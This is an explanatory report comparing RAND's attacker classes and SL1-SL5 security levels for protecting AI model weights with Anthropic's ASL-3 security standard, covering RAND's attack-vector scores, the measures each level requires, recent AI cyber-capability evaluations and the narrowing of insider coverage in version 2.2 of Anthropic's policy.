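# RAND's security levels for AI model weights and Anthropic's ASL-3 and ASL-4 goals

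## How RAND classifies attackers and the ways to steal model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, released in May 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, examines how weights could be stolen and what it would take to prevent that. It uses two matched scales. The operational capacity (OC) scale ranks attacking operations by resources and skill, from OC1 to OC5. The security level (SL) scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and gives the security a system needs to thwart operations of the same number, so a system needs SL3 to thwart OC3 operations.

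Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its own levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that ties the safeguards around a model to the dangers the model poses. Anthropic calls its tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASL), and only part of each tier concerns the theft of weights. The ASL scale is separate from RAND's SL scale, so ASL-3 and ASL-4 are not the same as SL3 and SL4. RAND offered its levels as a "rough blueprint" for companies with policies like the RSP because, in RAND's view, none of those policies yet had concrete plans for security measures.

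### Why the weights

RAND (2024) gave two reasons for concentrating on weights rather than on training data or architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts. One is that stealing the weights spares a thief the work and expense of training the model. The weights are the end product of all the computing power, data and research that went into it, and RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Instead of assembling those inputs again, a thief needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

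The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the architecture or training data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most people who work with the model never need the whole file, so the company can restrict access to a narrow interface. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the company never had sole control of it.

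RAND's analysis does not cover sabotage of a model or misuse through its ordinary public interface. It also excludes models whose developers have already published the weights, since protecting one copy would not keep others from getting them.

### Who made the scale

The 2024 study followed an interim report of 2023. Five of its six authors, led by Sella Nevo, worked at RAND; the sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the company Pattern Labs. Their main source was a set of interviews with 32 experts (the conclusion gives 31):

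- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government specialists in information security for national security
- 6 prominent experts from the security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had earlier worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

Of the 32 experts, 14 worked for the kind of company the levels would apply to, and four more once had. They know the systems better than outsiders could, but they also have a stake in how demanding the levels are. RAND says that not every expert it consulted supports every conclusion. It thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic among the experts. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who later contributed to version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy. RAND's levels are therefore not a wholly outside standard for judging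 Anthropic.

### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND classifies operations, so the same capable hacker group can count as OC3 when it devotes months to one target and as OC2 when it attacks at random or gives the job low priority. Each class has rough limits on staff, time and money, and includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Starting position | Example |
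|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead | Famous criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees |
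| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

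OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, meaning people with authorised access who steal the weights or help a thief. Insiders may have little money or hacking skill, but RAND groups them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the particular measures only partly overlap. OC4 and OC5 differ partly in frequency. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas they keep OC5 efforts for a handful of targets.

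### The 38 attack vectors

RAND uses "attack vector" to mean one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. It lists 38 in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it altogether, AI-specific attacks, non-trivial access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence.

Some of the attacks are everyday crimes, such as tricking an employee into handing over a password or using a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the vendor and the security community. Others are specific to AI, such as model distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing the weight file. A side-channel attack extracts secrets from signals that equipment leaks, such as electromagnetic emissions. The human intelligence category includes bribery, extortion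 and placing an agent among the company's job candidates.

RAND listed an attack vector if there was evidence of its real use, or if most of the experts who commented on it considered it nascent but likely. For a few techniques of intelligence services, RAND had no public evidence but accepted the word of several experts who said such attacks had happened. Some attacks on the list are inexpensive. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

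### From scores to security levels

For each vector RAND estimated how feasible it is for each of the five classes. The procedure went like this:

1. Assume the target is an average technology company with only the security that everyone can readily get, which is RAND's SL1. If the vector consists of beating a particular defence, assume that the company has that defence.
2. Assume one operation, run by whichever actor in the class is best at this kind of attack.
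3. Count it as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.
4. Estimate the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to go ahead.
5. Convert the chance into a score. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

Experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the resulting scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and it discarded claims that known attacks contradicted.

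A simple rule then leads from scores to levels. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1. Five vectors, one for each level, show the range:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
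| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

For bribery, RAND gives amateurs and lone professionals a score of 1, so SL1 and SL2 don't have to defend against it. The score rises to 4 at OC3, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance that the best-placed operation of that class can buy useful help inside an ordinary technology company. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, where RAND's measures first include an insider threat programme.

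RAND doesn't always follow this rule exactly. The rule places zero-days at SL2, but RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers may have them in its comments on SL3. RAND acknowledges this looseness, explaining that it used the scores as a starting point and then revised the lists of measures with experts to allow for overlaps and backup layers of defence.

Applying the rule to the whole table adds 10 vectors at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1 at SL5. The largest increase is at SL3, the first level to include insiders and organised crime. RAND's text lists eight vectors that matter only against OC4 and OC5, but the table has nine. The extra one is military takeover, which becomes available only at OC5.

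Most of these nine require much more than hacking skill. Four are physical: evading entry controls, defeating hardware protection, armed break-in and military takeover. Two more are placing a candidate in a job at the organisation and putting pressure on the organisation itself. Such operations need patience, trained people on site and often a government that will shield them from the law. Under RAND's definitions, only attackers at OC4 and above have these resources. The remaining three are side-channel attacks, backdoors planted in security products or protocols, and model extraction.

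The rule deserves more suspicion than it gets because it relies on the score for a single operation. A score of 1 means that one operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, but, as RAND notes, repeated attempts raise the total risk. If ten independent operations each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. This matters especially for amateurs, because they are the most numerous attackers.

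### How reliable the scores are

The scores are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, where RAND found much less agreement among experts than for OC1 to OC3. Experts also largely agreed about conventional hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days were among the most disputed. Both kinds of disagreement affect SL4 and SL5, because the vectors that set those levels apart are mostly physical or human, and only the most capable attackers can use them.

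Many of RAND's national security interviewees reported that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate what states can do. RAND's interviews partly correct for this, but outsiders cannot check them. Most of RAND's analysis also assumes that the state attacker is foreign and working covertly. A company whose own government is willing to use its powers against it would find its weights much harder to protect than RAND's scores imply.

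The scores also describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. It did not mark finding zero-days or escalating access inside a network, though such hacking skills have advanced a lot since then.

### Whether AI has moved weaker attackers up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's cyber skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, but the networks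 were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside them.

A harder test came in December 2026, on a hardened corporate network called Zero Energy that AISI had built with no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, starting without credentials for its domains. The median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are within the budget and the few days that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker.

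That does not mean every amateur can now attack like a crime syndicate. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

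Safeguards probably matter most here, but they may not be effective for long. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag holds for attacks like Zero Energy, anyone able to run an open model could have comparable skill within months, and no company would be able to refuse the request.

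On this evidence, the OC1 and OC2 scores for software attacks now look too low. If the amateur's score for zero-days rose from 1 to 2, the rule would move defences against zero-days from SL2 down to SL1, and a company that had stopped at the old SL1 would no longer be safe from the attackers that level is meant to stop. The evidence does not cover bribery, break-ins or planted employees, where a hacking model is of little obvious use. State attackers also gain from AI, but many of their scores for software attacks are already 4 or 5, so those scores have little room to rise.

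*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest RAND has come to updating its 2024 scores. It keeps the same five attacker classes and reports expert ratings of 44 vectors, but it covers the theft of research know-how, so the 2024 scores for weights still stand. One result suggests that some attacks may have become easier. The experts judged software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs, whereas in 2024 tampering with code that a company builds into its own scored 1 for the same class (OC1). Part of that difference may come from the change of target, since know-how sits on many more machines than weights do. The ratings come from a May 2025 workshop, and the NCSC now considers cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş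 siber testini beş saatte*.

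## What each security level from SL1 to SL5 requires

RAND's benchmark for each security level lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to stop the corresponding class of attacker. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also meet the benchmarks for SL1 to SL3. They cover five settings: training, research, internal use, the public interface through which customers send queries, and copies that other organisations run on their own machines.

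The table shows how three protections change as the security level rises. One is the number of independent security layers, which are defences that should each keep the weights safe even if all the others fail.

| Level | Where the company keeps the weights | Independent layers | Controls on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers, encrypted | None listed | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log |
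| SL2 | On servers only, never on laptops | None listed | Tighter access and training, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated devices | 2 | Background checks for all staff, and screening every six months for those with access |
| SL4 | In physically separate setups with hardware limits on output | 4 | Programmes modelled on those for classified data and nuclear weapons, and occasional integrity tests |
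| SL5 | In a completely isolated network or in purpose-built secure devices | 8 | Nobody works on the system alone, and key staff get personal protection |

### SL1 and SL2

RAND defines SL1 as "a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts". Many of the measures in its SL1 benchmark, such as password rules, a second login factor and antivirus tools, come with modern cloud services and office software. Companies at this level do better with standard products, because home-made security is more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones.

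An SL2 system can "likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", which covers moderate-effort attacks and untargeted ones. SL2 mostly requires good industry practice without gaps. Staff who touch the weights log in with hardware security keys, outside testers examine the system before the company treats it as secure, and someone qualified is on call around the clock. The company also has to control every copy of the weights on its network.

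The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at this level. So a company can meet SL2 and still have its weights stolen by one employee with legitimate access.

### SL3

SL3 is for a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The central change is that even authorised employees can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They work through a restricted interface instead, and RAND suggests three designs:

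- Staff may use only functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and get text back, while researchers can train the model further without seeing its weights. The review has to be strict. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program that calls it often enough gets them all.
- Staff may run any code they like on the weights, but the machine limits what comes out, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
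- Staff may work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

Many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models or studying their internals, fit none of these designs, so SL3 is the first level that seriously changes how researchers work. It also allows at most 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

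The insider programme relies partly on colleagues to notice worrying behaviour, so staff learn what to report and how. RAND cites a US Defense Department report showing that in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in conviction, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. An elite outside team also attacks the system, using employee credentials and access to its code, to test how far a real insider would get.

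Suppliers whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company. Weights in the cloud must be kept on machines that no other customer shares and on a network reserved for sensitive data.

The security team needs at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. In a company of more than 2,000 people, 5 per cent is already more than the 100 or so that RAND names for SL4, so the size of the security team is a poor sign of which level a large company has reached.

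### SL4

An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". At this level, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. This setup connects to the outside only through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.

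Changes to the interface code must wait at least 24 hours before approval. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. Logs go to a separate network through one-way links, so nobody can edit them afterwards.

The benchmark also includes confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while processing it. RAND specifies that this hardware must resist physical attack, hold the only key to the weights, and run only approved code that releases only the model's answers. In mid-2024, confidential computing for AI chips did not resist physical attack and was not ready for production.

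The four independent layers are needed because a state attacker may hold many zero-days at once. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating two would be 25 per cent, four about 6 per cent and eight 0.4 per cent. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if one administrator had power over three of them.

SL4's requirements extend well beyond the security team. The company must vet its investors and let the security team veto product decisions. Someone must audit the code inside all hardware, and RAND names AI chips and network cards as large gaps in this auditing. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the software review because they depend on so many other packages. RAND also suspects that a standard cloud service cannot provide the required isolation.

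### How much output limits help

The limits at SL3 apply only to some interfaces. At SL4 they apply to every continuous connection out of the protected setup, and hardware such as limited-bandwidth cables enforces them. RAND gives an example limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but says the right threshold needs more research.

For example, if a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, stealing them at one megabit per second would take 8 million seconds. That gives the defenders about 93 days to notice. Under the 5 per cent limit, the connection would run at about 13 kilobits per second and the theft would take 20 years.

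A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, and a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size, which cuts the 93 days to about 9.

Some of the experts called such limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. How much harm they would do depends largely on who uses the model. A connection limited to 13 kilobits per second carries about 1,600 characters of plain text each second. RAND estimates that a person reads at most about 100 bits per second, so the connection could serve about 125 people reading at once. That might be enough for a research group, but it is far too little for a popular chatbot. More setups would raise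 the total, but each would hold another copy of the weights to defend.

RAND's example quotas for the second SL3 design could allow far more data to leave than the suggested limit, which is below 1 per cent of the weights. RAND suggests that each researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 60 per cent of the weights of a one-terabyte model.

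### SL5 and why it was not possible

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It describes systems at those levels as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions.

Training and most research move to a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month, including on paper. A one-terabyte model could still get out in 20 months at that rate, so the review matters more than the limit. Each storage device that carries data out must also have room for no more than a hundredth of the weights.

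Armed guards protect the site, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. If the company loses a key to the weights, it loses the data for good, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. When the system fails, it stays down until someone can fix it without breaking a security rule.

Isolation does not work for a product that customers use over the internet. RAND believed standard tools and practices could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible".

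The missing technology is a version of the hardware security module (HSM) for machine learning. An HSM is a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. RAND wants a similar device that holds the weights, answers queries and allows limited further training, but has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Developers would have to work out how to copy weights to more devices when demand rises, how to keep many chips in step during training, and how to stop attackers from reconstructing the weights from the outputs. The device would not prevent people from misusing the model through its normal interface.

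RAND believes engineers can develop these measures, since it left out those that need novel research or may not be feasible. But some of the work could take years, and RAND expects companies to need help from the national security community. Intelligence and defence agencies know which hardware suppliers they trust and how to build casings that resist advanced physical attack. They also have the full specifications for protecting top secret information, which SL5 systems must meet. Staff with access may also need counterintelligence support, which a private company would struggle to provide alone.

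### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about whether the measures would make any difference. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker. If so, most of the cost of SL4 and SL5 is wasted. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case even SL5 would not protect a model that a leading state badly wants.

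Experts were also divided over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND hopes better interfaces will ease the problem, since people who cannot copy the weights are less of a risk. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that solid basic infrastructure is valuable and that confidential computing is the next strategic step.

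The experts agreed more on which measures belong in each benchmark than on which ones matter most. This makes it hard to judge a company by the lists, since one with half of the SL4 measures may have most of the protection or very little of it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in, such as a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights.

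### What the levels are not

RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a company may reach the same goal by slightly different means. The levels match security measures to the attackers they would probably stop, but someone else has to decide which attackers matter for a given model, and therefore how much security it needs.

A more basic objection is that documents of this kind equate enforcing a policy with security. A company can follow every rule and still have its weights stolen if the rules leave something out. It may also replace a costly measure with a weaker one and call the two equivalent, which is easier when the framework allows different ways of meeting a requirement.

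RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from a company's own security needs. But an overly flexible one can leave a company insecure even if it follows the instructions, and can lead companies to very different ideas of good security. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a powerful model could harm many other people, so RAND leans towards prescription.

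This is a fair argument for having levels, but it doesn't show that a company which completes a list is secure. The testing requirements answer the objection better. At SL4, for example, the company keeps the weights alongside software that constantly tries to copy itself out to the internet, and a human team also tries to smuggle information out. If either succeeds, the test has revealed a gap, even if everyone followed the rules.

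### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn SL5 into formal requirements. The draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 with members from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Four Anthropic employees are listed in the acknowledgements, which according to the draft does not imply endorsement.

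The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that companies must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It also aims to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage, whereas the 2024 benchmark covers only the theft of weights.

In the design, a company runs an isolated network that may link several sites. The network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves" that hold the models, each within one building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and try out programs there. Experiments that the models design run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

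The buildings must meet rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive information, including shielding against leaked signals. Staff fall into five sensitivity tiers, and only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem of serving customers safely, because their network supports training and internal use and has no public-facing parts. They expect frontier models to become valuable mainly for automating AI research inside the company, so a model could justify its cost without ever going online. Internal use also makes output limits more practical, because the company can process results inside the enclave and send out only what it needs. A company that wants to sell access to the same model would still need something like the missing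 HSM.

The hardware is not ready either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on a protected part of the main processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement, and whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. If no link can, training one model across several sites may become impractical.

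According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5, and on the default path companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research, which is the situation the draft standard is mainly for.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also set five security levels for research know-how. Each adds measures to the weight security level of the same number. The main principle is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people or machines hold all of it, because a thief can pick up an insight from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

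## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard measured against SL3

The ASL-3 Security Standard is the part of ASL-3 that protects model weights from theft. Anthropic activated it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard starts from a list of attackers Anthropic wants to stop, so the simplest way to compare it with SL3 is to check that list against OC3, the class of crime syndicates and insiders that SL3 has to stop.

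RAND's SL3 requires protection against both cybercrime syndicates and insiders. ASL-3 covers the syndicates, but eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covers the threat from employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore falls short of SL3 as RAND defines it.

### The attackers on Anthropic's list

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could not do so "without significant expense". It counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

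Anthropic based the measures in version 1.0 on RAND's then-unpublished report. Staff would reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Insider threat programmes would require more than one person to approve sensitive steps, and a dedicated team with access to the company's designs and code would test for insider threats. All three measures have close counterparts in the SL3 benchmark that RAND published the following year.

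Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was less specific about measures and more specific about attackers. It changed the goal to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".

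The ASL-3 standard no longer covered state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and Anthropic dropped its promise to make theft expensive for states. It made these changes because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm.

That reasoning suits one of the triggers for ASL-3, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training get and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A state with its own weapons experts gains little from such help. The reasoning is weaker for the other trigger, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, because a rival state could use a stolen copy to speed up its own AI research.

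### What changed for insiders

Every version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2.0 has kept Anthropic's employees on the list, but a footnote limits what that means. Version 2.1 (March 2025) kept the footnote from 2.0, and version 2.2 (effective 14 May 2025) replaced it.

| Part of the footnote | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | Controls "to mitigate most insider risk" | Controls "to mitigate basic insider risk" |
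| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What "sophisticated" means | No definition | Having standing access to systems that process model weights, or being able to request temporary access |
| When protection will improve | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for "higher security levels" |

Under the old wording, an insider was out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Under the new wording, either condition is enough. The new wording also defines sophistication by access, not skill, so a disgruntled researcher with no hacking ability and no foreign backers counts as a sophisticated insider if they can request temporary access to those systems.

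The only insiders left in scope are people who have no such access, cannot request it and do not work for a state. To steal the weights, they would first have to break through other controls or use a colleague's account. The footnote does not define which systems count as ones that "process" weights, so it is unclear how many employees the exclusion covers. If they include the ordinary tools for training and studying models, most of the technical staff could be out of scope.

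### Matching the list to RAND's classes

The standard cites *Securing AI Model Weights* only as one of several sources of guidance to follow "where appropriate", and it does not specify an SL. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on implementing ASL-3, does not claim an SL equivalent for its security measures either. Every match in the last column below is therefore an inference from the two sets of definitions.

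| Attacker | In scope since May 2025 | Closest RAND class (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | OC1 to OC3, depending on skill and effort |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | Yes | OC3 |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes | OC2 or OC3 |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3, or higher with a very rich sponsor |
| Untargeted state campaigns | Yes | OC2 or OC3 |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes | OC3, but only some of its insiders |
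| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| Insiders working for a state | No | OC4 or OC5 |
| State operations aimed at Anthropic | No | OC4 or OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 |

Whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard meets SL3 depends on whether it protects against employees with access, since an SL3 system should be able to stop such insiders. A company that could stop every criminal group would still fall short of SL3 if one of its researchers could steal the weights.

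Versions 2.0 and 2.1 came much closer to SL3. They left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, whom RAND would probably count under OC4, so the attackers they covered roughly matched OC3. Since version 2.2, the goal has been between SL2 and SL3. It is higher than SL2 because SL2 leaves out crime syndicates and all insiders.

ASL-3 seems to go further than SL3 in covering corporate espionage teams, since a large company could easily spend more than the $1 million that RAND allows for OC3. Its coverage of state campaigns is a weaker example, because RAND's classes depend on the operation. A state hacking group that tries known methods on thousands of targets would probably count as OC2 or OC3, although it has legal protection and infrastructure that a criminal group lacks.

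The exclusion also weakens the promise to stop criminals, since RAND rated bribery as likely to work for the best-placed criminals. If a crime syndicate bribes a researcher who can request access to the weights, the standard covers the syndicate but not the researcher, and it has no rule for that case. Anthropic did consider the similar threat of employees being coerced, which its activation report lists among the physical attacks.

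Hackers can also take over an employee's account without the employee's help. They would then have much of the same technical access as an insider whom Anthropic doesn't promise to stop, though they may lack the employee's physical security key and can't persuade a colleague in person. Still, a company probably can't be highly protected against gangs that hijack its employees' accounts unless it is also fairly well protected against the employees themselves.

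The footnote limits what Anthropic promises, but its security measures may achieve more than that. Some of the controls it introduced in May 2025 would hinder insiders as well as outsiders.

### What Anthropic put in place

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this protection, but could not rule it out. It said it might go back to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model didn't need ASL-3.

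The activation report groups the threats into six broad attack vectors, compared with RAND's 38: employee devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, cloud systems, attackers who widen their existing access, and the removal of the data itself. The examples do not include model distillation, though version 1.0 had required limits on how many queries each set of credentials could make.

Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new controls. The two most directly relevant to weight theft are two-party control and limits on outgoing bandwidth.

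Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. A single stolen account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. The control also covers the employees whom version 2.2 leaves out of scope. However, a colleague who trusts the person asking may not examine the reason closely.

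The bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Like RAND's output limits, they slow down a theft whoever the thief is. But Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and said it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. This implies that they weren't yet low enough in May 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

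The next table sets the disclosed measures against some of RAND's requirements. The ratings are inferences from Anthropic's descriptions, as of May 2025.

| Level | RAND's requirement | What Anthropic disclosed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Weights in a few central places, on dedicated devices | Restricted storage locations | Partly met |
| SL3 | Interfaces that stop authorised staff from reading the weights | Two-party approval for temporary access | Partly met |
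| SL3 | Caps on how many people have access | No number | Not disclosed |
| SL3 | Two people approve every change to sensitive code | Extra reviews for some changes, signed code, named teams for critical parts | Partly met |
| SL3 | Background checks for all staff, repeated screening for those with access | Nothing | Not disclosed |
| SL3 | Elite outside testers who start with employee credentials and code | Simulated attacks by outside experts, with no details of their starting access | Partly met |
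| SL3 | Suppliers as secure as the company | Equivalent controls at partners that host the models, including protection against insiders | Partly met |
| SL3 | Cloud machines that no other customer shares | "Logical separation" at partners | Not disclosed |
| SL3 | Security team of at least 5 per cent of staff | 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles | Met |
| SL3 | Two independent layers of defence | Many controls, but no account of whether they could fail together | Not disclosed |
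| SL4 | Hardware limits on every continuous connection out | Preliminary bandwidth limits, with no rate and no mention of special hardware | Partly met |
| SL4 | A physically separate setup for the weights | Isolated networks as a possible future step | Not disclosed |
| SL4 | Confidential computing that resists physical attack | Nothing | Not disclosed |
| SL4 | Logs sent to a separate network through one-way links | Central logs with automated analysis | Not disclosed |
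| SL4 | A 24-hour wait before approving changes to interface code | Nothing | Not disclosed |

Only the size of the security team clearly meets RAND's requirement, and it is one of the weakest signs of how secure a large company is. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of version 2.0, quotes Anthropic as saying in May 2024 that around 8 per cent of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow. A year later the share had fallen to 5.2 per cent, near the bottom of the standard's expected range of 5 to 10 per cent. The number of security staff may still have risen if the company grew quickly.

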